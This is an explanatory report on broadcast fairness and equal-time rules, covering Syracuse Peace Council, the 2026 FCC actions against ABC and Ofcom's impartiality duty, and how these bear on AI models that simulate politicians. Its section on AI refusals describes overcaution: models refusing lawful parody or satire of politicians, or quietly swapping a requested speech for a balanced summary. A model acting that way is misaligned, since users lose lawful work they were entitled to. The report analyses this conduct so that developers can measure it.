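The Peace Council appealed and lost. The D.C. Circuit's *Syracuse Peace Council v. Federal Communications Commission* (1989) assesses the evidence carefully and gives each side less support than people often assume. The judges agreed that the broadcasters' accounts were anecdotes and not a valid sample. They also noted that critics had discounted 33 of the accounts, including 11 in which a station had faced a complaint but showed no sign of having changed its behaviour. But nobody had suggested a better method. The doctrine had applied to every station since 1949, so the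 FCC had no unregulated stations for comparison.

The court accepted that a rule that burdens speech will often deter it. The judges considered whether the doctrine had suppressed more coverage than it produced, and wrote that they were "frankly uncertain how anyone could be sure either way". They upheld the repeal because the FCC was entitled to make the policy judgement. Magarian (2012) notes that they did not rule on whether the doctrine was constitutional.

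The evidence had not improved much by the time the FCC defended the two offshoot rules on personal attacks and political editorials. Commissioner Susan Ness objected that broadcasters who wanted those rules repealed relied on "a biased survey, conducted 16 years ago". Magarian explains that the court ended the rules in 2000 because the FCC had never ruled on requests to reconsider them. The court did not find that the rules had chilled speech.

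### News and talk on the radio after 1987

Repeal of the Fairness Doctrine made possible a before-and-after comparison that the judges had lacked. If the doctrine had discouraged stations from covering public affairs, coverage should have grown after repeal. Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, tested this on American radio and found a clear break in the trend around 1987.

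They used an industry yearbook that lists each station's main formats, those broadcast for more than 20 hours a week, and counted news, talk, news/talk and public affairs as informational. The figures appear in a companion article, Hazlett and Sosa (1998), in *"Chilling" the Internet?*. On the AM band, informational formats rose from 4.29% of the total in 1975 to 27.60% in 1995. Almost all of that growth came after repeal in 1987. The share rose by about 2.4 percentage points in the twelve years before repeal and by 20.9 points in the eight years after. On FM, it rose only from 4.64% to 7.39% between 1975 and 1995.

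Growth in the number of stations cannot account for the change, since the number of AM stations grew by only 11% in twenty years. The FCC's removal of other radio rules in 1981 cannot explain it either, because it had little effect on informational programming. People who had predicted that stations would abandon public affairs once the duty ended were wrong, at least about AM.

AM stations may have been giving up music for commercial reasons, and that possibility is harder to rule out. FM sounds better, and it overtook AM in share of listening in 1979. Speech loses less than music does on AM, so AM stations had good reason to switch to talk whatever the FCC did. A table that the Cato Institute published with its version of the companion article shows how widely AM stations were changing. The first row adds up the four informational formats.

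| AM format | Stations in 1975 | Stations in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| News, talk, news/talk and public affairs | 215 | 1,563 |
| Religious | 142 | 597 |
| Spanish | 62 | 286 |
| Sports | 0 | 325 |
| Middle-of-the-road music | 1,404 | 333 |
| Top 40 | 254 | 70 |

The fairness doctrine gave stations no obvious reason to avoid sports or Spanish-language programmes, yet both grew rapidly, which suggests AM stations were looking for almost anything to replace pop music. But informational formats grew faster than religious or Spanish-language ones. The timing also gives Hazlett and Sosa some support, because the change should probably have begun well before 1987 if FM had been the only cause.

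Satellite distribution and syndication fit the timing better. A small station could replace its disc jockeys with a national talk show delivered by satellite, and Rush Limbaugh's programme went national in 1988, a year after repeal. Annual data on formats cannot separate the effect of syndication from that of repeal. Both may have contributed, since a station that carried three hours of Limbaugh a day under the old doctrine would have had to think about contrasting views. The Pew Research Center reports that Andrew Schwartzman, a lawyer at the Media Access Project, disputes the popular belief that repeal created conservative talk radio. Schwartzman was not a neutral observer either, since he had represented the Syracuse Peace Council in its appeal.

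FM might have served as a comparison group, because the doctrine ended on AM and FM on the same day. The much smaller rise on FM shows that repeal alone did not turn music stations into talk stations. But Hazlett and Sosa left FM out of their statistical test because the yearbook had changed how it reported FM formats.

A station's format is also a crude measure of what listeners heard. If 300 stations carry the same host, the yearbook counts 300 informational stations, though the public has gained only one new host. The data do not show whether those stations presented contrasting views, which was the doctrine's other purpose. Hazlett and Sosa's results make it likely that the doctrine held back some talk programming, but they do not show how much.

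### Candidates on talk shows in 2026

The FCC's January 2026 notice left talk shows unsure whether the news exemption from the equal-time rule covered them, which created a new test of whether such rules silence political speech. Soon afterwards, Stephen Colbert said CBS had told him not to air an interview with James Talarico, then a candidate in the Texas Democratic Senate primary. CBS denied this. According to TV Technology's *ABC Accuses FCC of Threatening to ‘Chill Critical Protected Speech’*, Colbert put the interview on YouTube, where it drew more than 9.4 million views.

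Whichever account is right, the interview moved rather than disappeared, and the dispute probably brought Talarico more attention than a normal broadcast would have. The same thing happened to Jimmy Kimmel's interview with him in September. But a candidate for a less prominent office cannot expect a cancelled interview to become national news.

The record of ABC's daytime show *The View* is better evidence, because an outsider counted the guests. In February the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, announced an investigation into whether the show broke the equal-time rule, after it too interviewed Talarico. The news site Semafor found that the show featured no candidates in competitive midterm races between that announcement and early July (Tani (2026), in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*). Vice President JD Vance and Senator Chris Murphy appeared, but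 neither was on the ballot. Senator Cory Booker, who also appeared, was up for re-election but had no primary challenger.

Tani also reports that a representative of New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, offered the show an interview with him and two congressional candidates he supported, Darializa Avila Chevalier and Claire Valdez. The show, interested in Mamdani but not the candidates, declined. One reason its staff gave, according to a person familiar with the conversations, was that they were being cautious about candidates during the inquiry. A network source gave Tani another explanation, that the show mostly books celebrities and national figures and would rarely invite several local politicians who had not yet won office.

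The count covers one programme for about five months, and Tani gives no figure for the same months of an earlier election year. ABC also gains from evidence of a chill because it is contesting the inquiry (Noveck (2026), in *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*), and its parent company, Disney, sued the FCC in August (Fondacaro (2026), in *Desperate*). Still, the show had welcomed candidates for most of its history and stopped when the FCC began investigating, before the agency had made any formal demand.

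For those five months, *The View* treated the parties more equally by inviting no candidate in a close race from either. Supporters of equal time would have wanted the show to correct the imbalance Columbus found among its guests by inviting more Republicans.

### Refusals by AI models

The clearest AI example of a chilling effect is the company Delphi's decision to bar every political organisation from its platform after OpenAI closed its account over Dean.Bot. That was probably more than OpenAI's rules required, because a political organisation may want a chatbot for something other than campaigning. But Delphi was a small firm that had just lost its supplier, so it had little reason to find out exactly what the rules allowed.

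A developer's broad rules can also stop lawful work directly, as Anthropic acknowledged when it narrowed its ban on campaign content. This differs from a chilling effect, which also stops speech that the rule allows. Models produce something like a chilling effect when they learn to decline harmful political requests and then decline harmless ones that look similar. For instance, a model might refuse to write a parody of a senator's resignation speech because the request contains most of the same words as a request for a fake one.

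Recent models seem to refuse ordinary political writing rarely, judging by Claude Mythos 5.1's low refusal rates in Anthropic's tests. But the results include no separate rate for parodies of politicians, so a developer could report very few refusals overall even if its model refused a large share of lawful satire.

There is a similar gap in OpenAI's estimate of how many requests for images of politicians ChatGPT rejected before the 2024 election. Some of those users presumably wanted a convincing fake and others wanted satire, such as the president riding a dinosaur, but the estimate doesn't count the two separately. OpenAI later switched to cartoons for some election requests, which should preserve some of the satire.

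Counting refusals also misses answers that evade the request. If a user asks for a senator's speech against a tax and gets a balanced summary of the tax debate, the model has not written the speech, but its answer would not count as a refusal. A balance rule would encourage more such evasions, because a model can satisfy it either by adding the other side's case or by weakening the senator's.

If a developer refuses a request, users may take it elsewhere, as Colbert took his interview to YouTube. The speech then still occurs, but without the labels and corrections that the first developer could have required.

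### Which rules lead to avoidance

The broadcast rules led stations to avoid political speech when airing it could trigger a duty, the duty was expensive, and the station could not be sure in advance whether it applied. *The View* had aired candidates for years while its exemption seemed secure.

An AI developer has no airtime to give up, so an equal-treatment rule gives it much less reason than a broadcaster to exclude politicians. The rule becomes burdensome only if the developer must test each portrayal before allowing it, which is another reason to reserve detailed testing for prominent politicians.

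| Rule | Does refusing everyone satisfy it? | Likely avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| If the model plays one candidate, it must play the rivals | Yes | Low, unless every portrayal needs testing first |
| Every simulation must include contrasting views | Yes | High: models decline, or write speeches that argue with themselves |
| The model must play any comparable politician on lawful request | No | Low |
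| Public bots and clones must carry a label | Yes | Low if the label is small and its wording fixed |
| No simulation may mislead people about who is speaking | Yes | Mostly among realistic parodies |

The third rule resembles the "reasonable access" provision for federal candidates, which a station cannot satisfy by ignoring all of them. A developer's own rule can similarly count refusing a lawful request as a failure, with a short list of exceptions such as fake confessions. The FCC's experience suggests that the developer must also enforce this rule. The fairness doctrine required stations to cover controversial issues, but they had little to fear from ignoring that requirement.

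The developer should also take on the duty to include rivals itself. If it required a civics website that simulated one senator to simulate her opponents too, the website, like a small radio station under a balance rule, might well simulate no one. The developer can instead let anyone else build the opponents on the same terms, at no cost to the website.

A large enough label can also be a burden. California's 2024 law would have required one that filled the frame of Christopher Kohls's parody, and a comedian would probably not bother to make a video under that rule. Vague rules also deter cautious people, which is another reason to define deception narrowly.

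### How a developer could measure lost speech

The D.C. Circuit could not compare stations under the fairness doctrine with similar stations not subject to it. A developer can make a similar comparison for an AI model by running it on the same requests with a rule switched on and then off.

To test whether a balance rule silences political speech, a developer first needs a set of requests that are plainly lawful and within its own policies, such as debate practice, classroom interviews, labelled parodies and speeches for fictional scenes. People from different parties should check the set, because someone who dislikes a politician may be too quick to call a speech in that politician's favour propaganda. The developer then counts full answers, refusals and answers that avoid the task. It also needs a second set, made up of deceptive requests, to find out what the rule achieves.

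The following figures are invented. Without the rule, the model fails to answer 30 of 1,000 lawful requests properly. With it, the model fails on 90, so the rule causes failures on a further 6% of lawful requests. Of 100 deceptive requests, the model stops 50 without the rule and 95 with it, a gain of 45 percentage points. On those figures alone, the rule seems well worth having.

But real users send far more lawful requests than deceptive ones. If the model receives 50,000 lawful requests and 500 deceptive ones in a month, the rule blocks or spoils 3,000 lawful answers and stops 225 deceptive ones, a ratio of about 13 to 1. That may be acceptable for preventing video clones of candidates withdrawing from a race, but it is a poor trade for private text role-play, where a deceptive user could write the fake statement by hand in a few minutes.

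This test misses people who no longer ask. A teacher whose class was refused three times last year may not try again, and a firm that reads a restrictive policy may never apply for an account. To detect them, the developer could first apply a rule to a random half of users and see whether the other half goes on to make more political requests. Hazlett and Sosa had no such comparison group, because the repeal applied to every station at once.

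The developer should not run that experiment on campaigns, because it would give one candidate better terms than another at random. The experiment should also end well before an election, because otherwise voters in the restricted half would be unable to question a simulated candidate when they most wanted to.

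## The FCC as judge of balance

A developer that measures how much lawful speech its own rules suppress is checking its own work, whereas broadcasters answered to the FCC, a government agency that also decided whether they could stay in business. The FCC ruled on fairness complaints for almost forty years, and in 2026 it was again investigating a network over the politicians the network had put on the air.

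### What happened to a complaint

A listener who thought a station had covered only one side of an issue first had to write to the station. If the reply did not satisfy her, she could write to the FCC, which relied on such letters because it did not monitor programmes itself. She had to name the station and the issue, give the date and time of the broadcast, and explain why the issue was controversial and important to the public. The hardest requirement was to give grounds for believing that the station had not presented the other side in any of its programmes, since it might have done so when she was not listening.

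If the complaint passed this threshold, FCC staff sent the station an inquiry, and the station had to search its records and defend its coverage. The staff then ruled, and the losing side could appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court. A station that lost usually only had to explain how it would present the missing view. But the FCC could consider the complaint again when the station's licence came up for renewal, which happened every three years in the 1970s.

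The FCC pursued very few of the fairness complaints it received. Its 1974 Fairness Report records about 2,400 complaints in fiscal year 1973, of which the agency forwarded 94 to stations. By one widely cited count, about 4,300 complaints over fiscal years 1973 and 1974 led to 19 findings against stations, or fewer than one in 200.

Supporters of the doctrine could reasonably cite these numbers as proof that its burden on stations was light. But a count of adverse findings leaves out stations like KREM-TV in Spokane, which won its case but paid heavily to defend itself. The numbers also show how much depended on the staff, who decided which 94 stations would have to answer.

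### What the pensions documentary was about

In September 1972 NBC broadcast the documentary *Pensions: The Broken Promise*. It interviewed people who had worked for decades expecting a company pension and received nothing, in some cases because their employer had closed the plant. Near the end the presenter, Edwin Newman, said there were also many good plans. Accuracy in Media, a conservative group that monitors the press, complained that NBC had given a one-sided account of private pensions, and NBC later had to defend the programme before the FCC and in court.

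NBC replied that the programme was about abuses in some pension plans, which nobody defended, so there was no controversy to balance. The FCC's staff, and then the commissioners in December 1973, decided that it was about the private pension system as a whole and whether it needed regulation, which people did disagree about. Whether NBC had broken the rule therefore depended on how one summarised the programme.

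In 1974 a federal appeals court ruled two to one for NBC. Judge Harold Leventhal wrote that the FCC should have asked whether NBC's description of its own programme was reasonable, instead of choosing the description it preferred. Congress had meanwhile passed a law to protect pensions, and in 1975 the complaint was dismissed, leaving no lasting precedent.

Leventhal's test protects editors, but it also lets a station avoid the duty by defining its subject narrowly. An agency that judged simulated politicians would also have to decide how broadly to define a subject. If a simulated senator describes a constituent who lost her pension, the agency could treat the answer as a story about one employer or as an argument for regulation. It would have to decide this for conversations that nobody had planned as a programme.

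### The station that lost its licence

The FCC imposed the heaviest penalty on WXUR, a station near Philadelphia whose licence it refused to renew in 1970. A seminary led by Carl McIntire, a fundamentalist preacher with a nationally syndicated radio programme, had bought the station in 1965. Local religious and civic groups opposed the purchase because they expected the station to attack minorities and liberal churches. The FCC approved the purchase after the seminary promised to air other views, and the groups objected again when the licence came up for renewal.

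The FCC's hearing examiner recommended renewing WXUR's licence, but the commissioners overruled him, as had happened with Bob Shuler's station four decades earlier. They found that WXUR had violated the fairness doctrine and the personal-attack rule, and had misled the FCC about its planned programmes.

The three appeals judges who reviewed the case in 1972 disagreed. Judge Edward Tamm upheld all the findings. Judge J. Skelly Wright voted to uphold the decision only because the owners had misled the FCC. Judge David Bazelon, a liberal who had often supported the doctrine, dissented and argued that the FCC had silenced a station that carried views listeners could rarely hear elsewhere.

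Historians usually describe WXUR as the only station to lose its licence over the fairness doctrine. But the court's majority relied on the misrepresentation, so even this case does not establish that a station could lose its licence for unbalanced programming alone. Other stations still had good reason to notice when an outspoken broadcaster went off the air.

### How parties and presidents used complaints

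The doctrine let anyone complain, including political parties. In 1961 the union leaders Walter and Victor Reuther sent Attorney General Robert Kennedy a memorandum suggesting that federal agencies, including the FCC, be used against the radical right. Bill Ruder, who had served in President Kennedy's Commerce Department, later told Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, that the strategy had been "to challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until broadcasting became too expensive for them. Friendly published the remark in his 1976 book *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment*. He also reported that the Democratic National Committee had subsidised the book on Barry Goldwater by Fred Cook, whose complaint led to *Red Lion*.

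Ruder's account and the party's work against right-wing broadcasters in 1964 are well documented, but Cook denied that he had complained on the party's behalf, and historians disagree about how much damage the campaign did. Paul Matzko, the historian who called the doctrine a tool of established political interests, describes it as government censorship and blames it for much of the decline of right-wing radio in those years. Heather Hendershot's *What's Fair on the Air?* (2011) attributes the decline partly to the doctrine, but also to the tax authorities and the rise of a more effective conservative movement that no longer needed these preachers.

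Republicans used the same process. In July 1970 CBS gave the chairman of the Democratic National Committee, Lawrence O'Brien, 25 minutes to answer President Nixon's televised speeches. The Republican National Committee complained that O'Brien had attacked Nixon's party instead of discussing the issues Nixon had raised. The FCC, chaired by former Republican National Committee head Dean Burch, ordered CBS to give the Republicans time to reply to O'Brien. An appeals court reversed the order in 1971.

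Much of Nixon's pressure on broadcasters never became a formal complaint. In a 1969 memorandum, his aide Jeb Magruder proposed that the FCC monitor the networks once Burch took over. Another aide, Charles Colson, visited the heads of the networks in 1970 and reported that they grew more accommodating the harder he pressed. A White House tape from September 1972 records Nixon saying that the *Washington Post* would have "damnable, damnable problems" renewing its television licences. A few months later, groups that included Nixon supporters challenged the licences of the *Post*'s two Florida stations, but the *Post* kept both. The tape is good evidence of what Nixon wanted, but whether his staff organised the challenges is still disputed.

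### The inquiry into *The View*

In its January 2026 notice, the FCC limited the ruling on Jay Leno's *Tonight Show* to that one programme. It said it had seen no evidence that any talk show then on the air would qualify for the news exemption, and noted that in 1960 it had refused to exempt an earlier *Tonight Show*, hosted by Jack Paar. It invited stations that wanted certainty to petition for a ruling. The FCC played down the Leno decision as "staff-level", although staff of the same bureau also issued the notice.

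James Talarico appeared on *The View* on 2 February. Nine days later the FCC wrote to KTRK, the Houston station that ABC owns, according to *FCC Seeks Comment on Whether ABC's The View Qualifies* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein. The FCC asked whether KTRK considered the show a news interview programme and whether it had recorded the appearance in its political file. KTRK answered that the show was exempt and that it had therefore recorded nothing. On 26 March the FCC asked for more information and directed the station to file a petition, which meant ABC had to formally request a ruling it did not want.

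In its second letter, the FCC pointed out that 19 other ABC affiliates in Texas had recorded the appearance. Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, disputes what this proves in her letter to Disney's chief executive, *This Administration's Campaign of Censorship and Control Against Disney and ABC* (Gomez, 2026). Citing ABC's account, she writes that the affiliates filed more than two weeks after the broadcast, because the FCC had told them that filing would protect them from enforcement, and that it made KTRK no such offer. If that is right, the agency helped create the inconsistency it then cited against the station.

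ABC filed its petition on 7 May, and two weeks later the FCC (2026) asked the public whether *The View* qualified as news and whether the equal-time rule was constitutional. By July the agency had received more than 77,000 comments, Noveck reports, and ABC said "an undeniable majority" supported it. The comments are a poor measure of public opinion, since ABC had urged its viewers to write in. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, called that effort a campaign of misinformation.

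### The licence review and Disney's lawsuit

On 28 April the FCC also ordered Disney to apply early to renew the licences of all eight television stations that ABC owns, according to a later FCC notice (2026). Licences now last eight years, and some of these had almost five years left. Gomez writes that the agency had not used this power in more than half a century.

Representing the FCC in court, the US attorney Jeanine Pirro argued that the agency ordered early renewal because it needed more information for its investigation into whether Disney's diversity programmes discriminated illegally (Jacobson, 2026, *FCC Pleads Again To Appeals Court To Toss ABC Lawsuit*). That investigation had been under way since March 2025 and had nothing to do with equal time. But the order came shortly after a joke by Jimmy Kimmel had infuriated President Trump. In July Carr himself linked the review to programming,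 saying that ABC's decision not to broadcast a speech by Trump would count in it (Rowe, 2026, *Carr says ABC decision to not broadcast Trump speech will factor in*).

Disney and ABC sued on 18 August, telling the court that the review was an "existential threat" and retaliation for speech (Noveck, 2026, *Jimmy Kimmel feud with Trump escalates to ABC suing the FCC*). On 20 August, Judge Loren AliKhan initially denied Disney a hearing within days and planned one for October, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Biden Judge Hands Round 1 to FCC Chairman Brendan Carr*. At that hearing, ABC's lawyer compared the review to a looming execution by guillotine and said it was already affecting editorial decisions, according to PBS News' *ABC and Trump's FCC battle in federal court over free speech* (2026).

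On 25 November AliKhan refused to dismiss the lawsuit and issued a preliminary injunction, which stops the review while the case continues. "This is not a close case," she wrote (quoted in de Guzman, 2026, *‘Not a Close Case:’ Judge Strikes Down Trump Administration’s Targeting of ABC*). She counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences over its editorial decisions. She also found that Disney had answered every question in the diversity investigation, which weakened the argument that the FCC needed the renewals to get information. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that she also rejected the FCC's argument that a court had to wait until the agency had refused a licence.

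The injunction is not a final judgment. AliKhan found that the companies were likely to prove retaliation (Lindsay, 2026, *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order*). The FCC vowed to keep fighting, and in *Disney scores a court victory over the FCC in 1st Amendment lawsuit*, Terence (2026) expected the dispute to reach the Supreme Court. The table separates the two proceedings, which news coverage often treats as one.

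| | *The View* inquiry | Licence review |
|---|---|---|
| First formal step | Letter to KTRK, 11 February | Order to Disney, 28 April |
| FCC's stated concern | Equal time for candidates' rivals | Discrimination in Disney's diversity programmes |
| What ABC could lose | The show's news exemption | The licences of eight stations |
| Early December 2026 | Apparently no ruling | Stopped by the injunction |

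### The FCC's case and the critics' case

The FCC begins its argument about *The View* with the statute. The equal-time rule does not forbid any interview, and the news exemption has always depended on why a programme chose its guests. The law does not require the FCC to assume that a comedy or chat show chose them for their news value.

Carr adds that broadcasters get free use of public airwaves worth billions of dollars and in return have to serve the public interest. This is *Red Lion*'s argument in commercial terms, and it keeps some of its force because cable channels and websites still cannot use those frequencies.

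The evidence of partisan booking consists mostly of guest counts. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, counted 31 Democrats and no Republican officeholders among late-night shows' guests in the second half of 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *FCC warns late-night and daytime talk shows about political equal-time exemptions*. Two Republican campaign committees told the FCC that by April 2026, 27 guests on *The View* had defended liberal views and only one had offered a conservative perspective.

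The strongest argument in ABC's *Reply Comments in Support of Petition for Declaratory Ruling* (2026) is that the FCC ruled in 2002 that *The View* was a news interview programme, and that the show still meets the same three conditions. The FCC now calls that ruling a letter from a staffer, but ABC replies that the responsible bureau issued it with the commission's delegated authority. The test concerns how producers choose guests, so it matters little that only one of the present hosts was on the show in 2002, as opponents point out.

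ABC also objects to the counts. Like Columbus's, they are weak because they include guests who were not candidates and leave out people who declined an invitation. ABC could have settled the question of who declined by publishing all its invitations.

ABC argues that hosts' opinions have never mattered to the FCC. In 2006 the FCC exempted radio programmes hosted by Nebraska's governor, Dave Heineman, and one of its senators, Ben Nelson. It is hard to see why a serving politician can present a genuine news interview but an opinionated comedian cannot.

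The critics' most damaging charge is that the FCC enforces the same rule differently on television and radio. Terry and Ugland's *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* contrasts the treatment of late-night television with that of talk radio. The statute covers both, but the January notice addressed only television. *FCC Equal Opportunities Rule May Apply to Talk Shows* suggests that the notice's reasoning would apply equally to radio. Conservatives dominate talk radio and critics of Trump dominate late-night comedy, so limiting the notice to television in effect singled out Trump's critics.

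The Center for American Rights, which opposed ABC's petition, offers the neutral explanation that news and talk radio, unlike *The View*, is about 90% news commentary and interviews. ABC replies that the group gave no source for the figure. Even if the figure is right, a radio host who talks about politics all day can choose guests to help a candidate at least as easily as a daytime chat show host can.

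TechFreedom, the Authors Guild and other groups went further and accused the FCC of retaliation under a "veneer of legal process", in a filing quoted in MediaPost's *First Amendment Watchdogs Blast FCC Over 'The View' Investigation* (2026). The evidence of retaliation is stronger in the licence review, where Trump and Carr supplied much of it themselves, than in the inquiry into *The View*. An honest regulator could have asked whether a 24-year-old ruling still fitted the show, although it is harder to explain why it would have put the question only to television broadcasters.

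### Weaknesses in the design

Vague standards made many of these disputes possible. The FCC has to decide whether producers booked Talarico for "newsworthiness" or for "partisan purposes", and a producer can easily have both motives. The pensions case similarly depended on what a programme was really about. By contrast, when Trump's campaign asked NBC for time after Kamala Harris's sketch, anyone could check whether NBC provided it. It would be safer to let officials enforce a law on simulated politicians if compliance were equally easy to check, as it would be with a rule that a model must agree to play both candidates.

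Even a precise rule leaves an agency free to choose whom to investigate. Gomez cites ABC's claim that other broadcasters in the same markets interviewed candidates without recording that they had done so, and received no letter. This choice is hard to challenge because an agency with limited staff can always explain why it started with one company. An AI regulator would have less room for favouritism if it had to run the same tests on every large developer than if it chose which complaints to pursue.

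The process can also punish a company that has broken no rule. By May, Disney had produced more than 11,000 pages of documents, with no finding against it. Gomez borrows an image that Justice Neil Gorsuch took from Thurgood Marshall, the sword of Damocles, which is useful because it hangs over someone, whether or not it falls. AliKhan similarly held that early renewal could "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness". An AI developer might have to hand over every record of how it trained a model to portray the president, and delay the model's release until the agency had read them.

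Finally, the judgement can change with the administration. In late 2024 an outside group complained that ABC had distorted the news in the way it moderated that year's presidential debate. FCC staff dismissed the complaint in January 2025 as contrary to the First Amendment. Under Carr the agency revived the same complaint. The president appoints the commissioners and picks the chairman, and Democrats and Republicans have both used the FCC's powers against their critics. ABC warns that if the FCC denies its show an exemption today, it could deny one to someone else's show "when the gavel changes hands".

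These faults do not all come from the equal-time rule. The FCC could have threatened Disney's licences even if Congress had repealed the rule years ago, because it based the threat on an investigation into discrimination. The threat mattered because Disney needs those licences to broadcast. AI developers need no such licence to publish a chatbot, so an official who dislikes how a model plays the president has less to threaten them with. A law requiring an agency's approval for each new model would give officials similar leverage, even if it never mentioned politicians.

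### The courts as a check

The courts restrained the FCC by reversing its orders on the pensions documentary and on the Republicans' reply to O'Brien, and by stopping the review of ABC's licences. The judges in these cases asked whether the agency had exceeded its powers or punished a speaker, which is a narrower question than what balance required and easier to answer from documents. They rarely had to decide what balance required.

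But a court acts only when someone sues, and few stations could afford to sue. Disney itself had agreed in December 2024 to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump, though many outside lawyers thought Disney could win. A local radio station facing the same regulator would probably have dropped the programme.

Officials also do not always change their conduct after they lose in court. In October 2026, another federal judge ordered the White House to stop excluding journalists from CNN, MS NOW and Politico. NPR reports that the administration appealed and continued to limit the journalists' access.

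AliKhan ruled 14 weeks after Disney sued, which was quick for such litigation; NBC had waited years. But her ruling still came nine months after the first letter to KTRK and three weeks after the midterm elections. Talarico had already won his Senate seat, and *The View* had stopped hosting candidates in the months before the vote.

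## Other possible judges of balance

Judge AliKhan stopped the FCC's review of ABC's licences, but it was not her job to decide who should judge political fairness instead. Several other bodies already do similar work. In Britain, a regulator makes the rulings, not ministers. AI developers test their own models, the US government sets terms for the AI it buys, and Meta funds a board that hears appeals. These bodies differ in who appoints them, what standard they apply, who can appeal and what they can order.

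### Ofcom and due impartiality

British broadcasters still have a duty much like the fairness doctrine. Parliament requires them to present news with "due impartiality", and the communications regulator, Ofcom, writes and enforces the detailed rules. Ministers appoint Ofcom's chair and its other non-executive board members, but do not decide its cases. Like the FCC, Ofcom also licenses commercial stations. It can make a station broadcast Ofcom's findings, fine the station or, in serious cases, revoke its licence. The station can challenge the ruling in court.

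Ofcom defines "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. A station does not have to give every view equal time or cover every argument. Its obligations depend partly on the type of programme, what the audience expects and how clearly the station signals its approach. Under an earlier statute, the *Broadcasting Act 1990*, the duty did not require "detachment from fundamental democratic principles".

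The duty is stricter for more important subjects. A station can balance its coverage of an ordinary political controversy over a series of linked programmes, but on a major one it must include a wide range of significant views in each programme or in clearly linked and timely ones. Presenters outside the news may argue for their own opinions if the programme or series adequately represents other views, but the company that owns the station may not use it to express its own political opinions. The same distinction in AI would let a model play a one-sided senator but stop the developer from using the model to promote its own politics.

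Ofcom's election rules are even stricter. During an election period, stations must give parties and independent candidates due weight, based on evidence of their past or current support. If a candidate takes part in an item about her constituency, the station must offer the major parties' candidates a chance to take part too. No candidate may present a programme of any kind, and discussion of election issues must stop when the polls open. Weighing support avoids the problem Lar Daly caused American stations, but it favours parties that are already popular.

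A station cannot meet the impartiality duty by pointing to what other media say. Ofcom fined the Russian state channel RT £200,000 over its 2018 coverage of Syria and the Salisbury poisonings. RT argued on appeal that its viewers already knew what everyone else thought and wanted the Russian perspective. The Court of Appeal ruled against it in 2021. A chatbot developer held to this standard could hardly defend a one-sided answer on immigration by saying the other side is easy to find online.

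### GB News v Ofcom

GB News, a British news and opinion channel, hires politicians as presenters. Jacob Rees-Mogg hosted its current affairs programme *State of the Nation* while he was a Conservative MP. In two episodes in 2023, he briefly broke off to read out urgent news or question a reporter about it. Ofcom's Rule 5.3 bars politicians from acting as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters in "any news programmes", except in unusual cases. In March 2024 Ofcom ruled that GB News had broken this rule and therefore also Rule 5.1, which requires news to be duly impartial.

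The High Court quashed both decisions in February 2025 (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court overturns Ofcom's decisions on breach of due impartiality rules*). The judge held that a programme cannot be both a news programme and a current affairs programme at the same time, so Rule 5.3 did not apply to Rees-Mogg's programme. According to MediaWrites' *The State of the Nation*, Ofcom also erred by treating the presence of a politician as proof that the news items were not duly impartial, when it should have assessed their impartiality in context.

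Ofcom (2025) chose not to reinvestigate the two programmes and withdrew three other decisions against GB News. It then proposed extending Rule 5.3 to news in any type of programme. The responses were "polarised", according to Wiggin's *Politicians presenting the news*, and Ofcom issued new guidance instead of extending the rule, which still covers only news programmes.

The court's second point is more useful for AI. A judge of simulations should have to show that a portrayal was unfair, and should not infer unfairness just because a partisan firm built the bot.

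Ofcom's critics disagree about which way it errs. Tettenborn (2025), in *Ofcom’s vendetta against GB News has got to stop*, called the judgment a "resounding court victory" for the channel. Others think Ofcom is too lenient because it lets serving politicians host opinionated programmes and accepts fairly brief mentions of the other side. In a letter to the *Daily Telegraph*, Ofcom replied that Parliament had set the impartiality duty, which had never meant strict neutrality or equal airtime. That is a fair reading of the law, but the flexibility also makes Ofcom's decisions hard to predict, and GB News had to go to court to find out what "news programme" meant.

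### The developer as its own judge

An AI developer is already the first judge of whether its models are balanced. It picks the people who decide and can change a model's standing instructions within hours. It also has evidence that no outsider has, including the training data and earlier versions of the model. Anthropic uses automated tools and an investigations team to find customers who break its election rules, but a politician who thinks the model itself is unfair can only ask the company to reconsider.

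The weakness is that admitting a mistake harms the developer. The developer also chooses which results to publish, and political pressure may influence what it looks for. In October 2025, after Anthropic was accused of building "woke AI", its chief executive publicly reassured the Trump administration that the company's chatbot would not spread ideological bias. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, compared the administration's pressure on AI companies to its treatment of broadcasters and universities.

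Anthropic published its test of even-handedness the next month. The test treats both sides' requests the same way, and its timing does not show that the pressure affected it. But a developer that hears mostly from one party's officials may look hardest for bias against that party.

### The government as a customer

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and the order names no dogma of the right.

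Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. So if a user asks for a speech in a senator's voice, writing it seems safe. A hidden instruction to make one party's senators sound foolish would break the rule. If a vendor has had time to fix a violation and the agency cancels the contract over it, the vendor must pay for removing the model.

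The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, issued the detailed guidance that December, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). A vendor must supply its usage policy, a summary of the model's training or test results, user guides and a way for users to report biased answers. An agency can also ask for results from tests that use pairs of political prompts. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) told its staff to include the principles in all new contracts and orders for language models.

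The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised it in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

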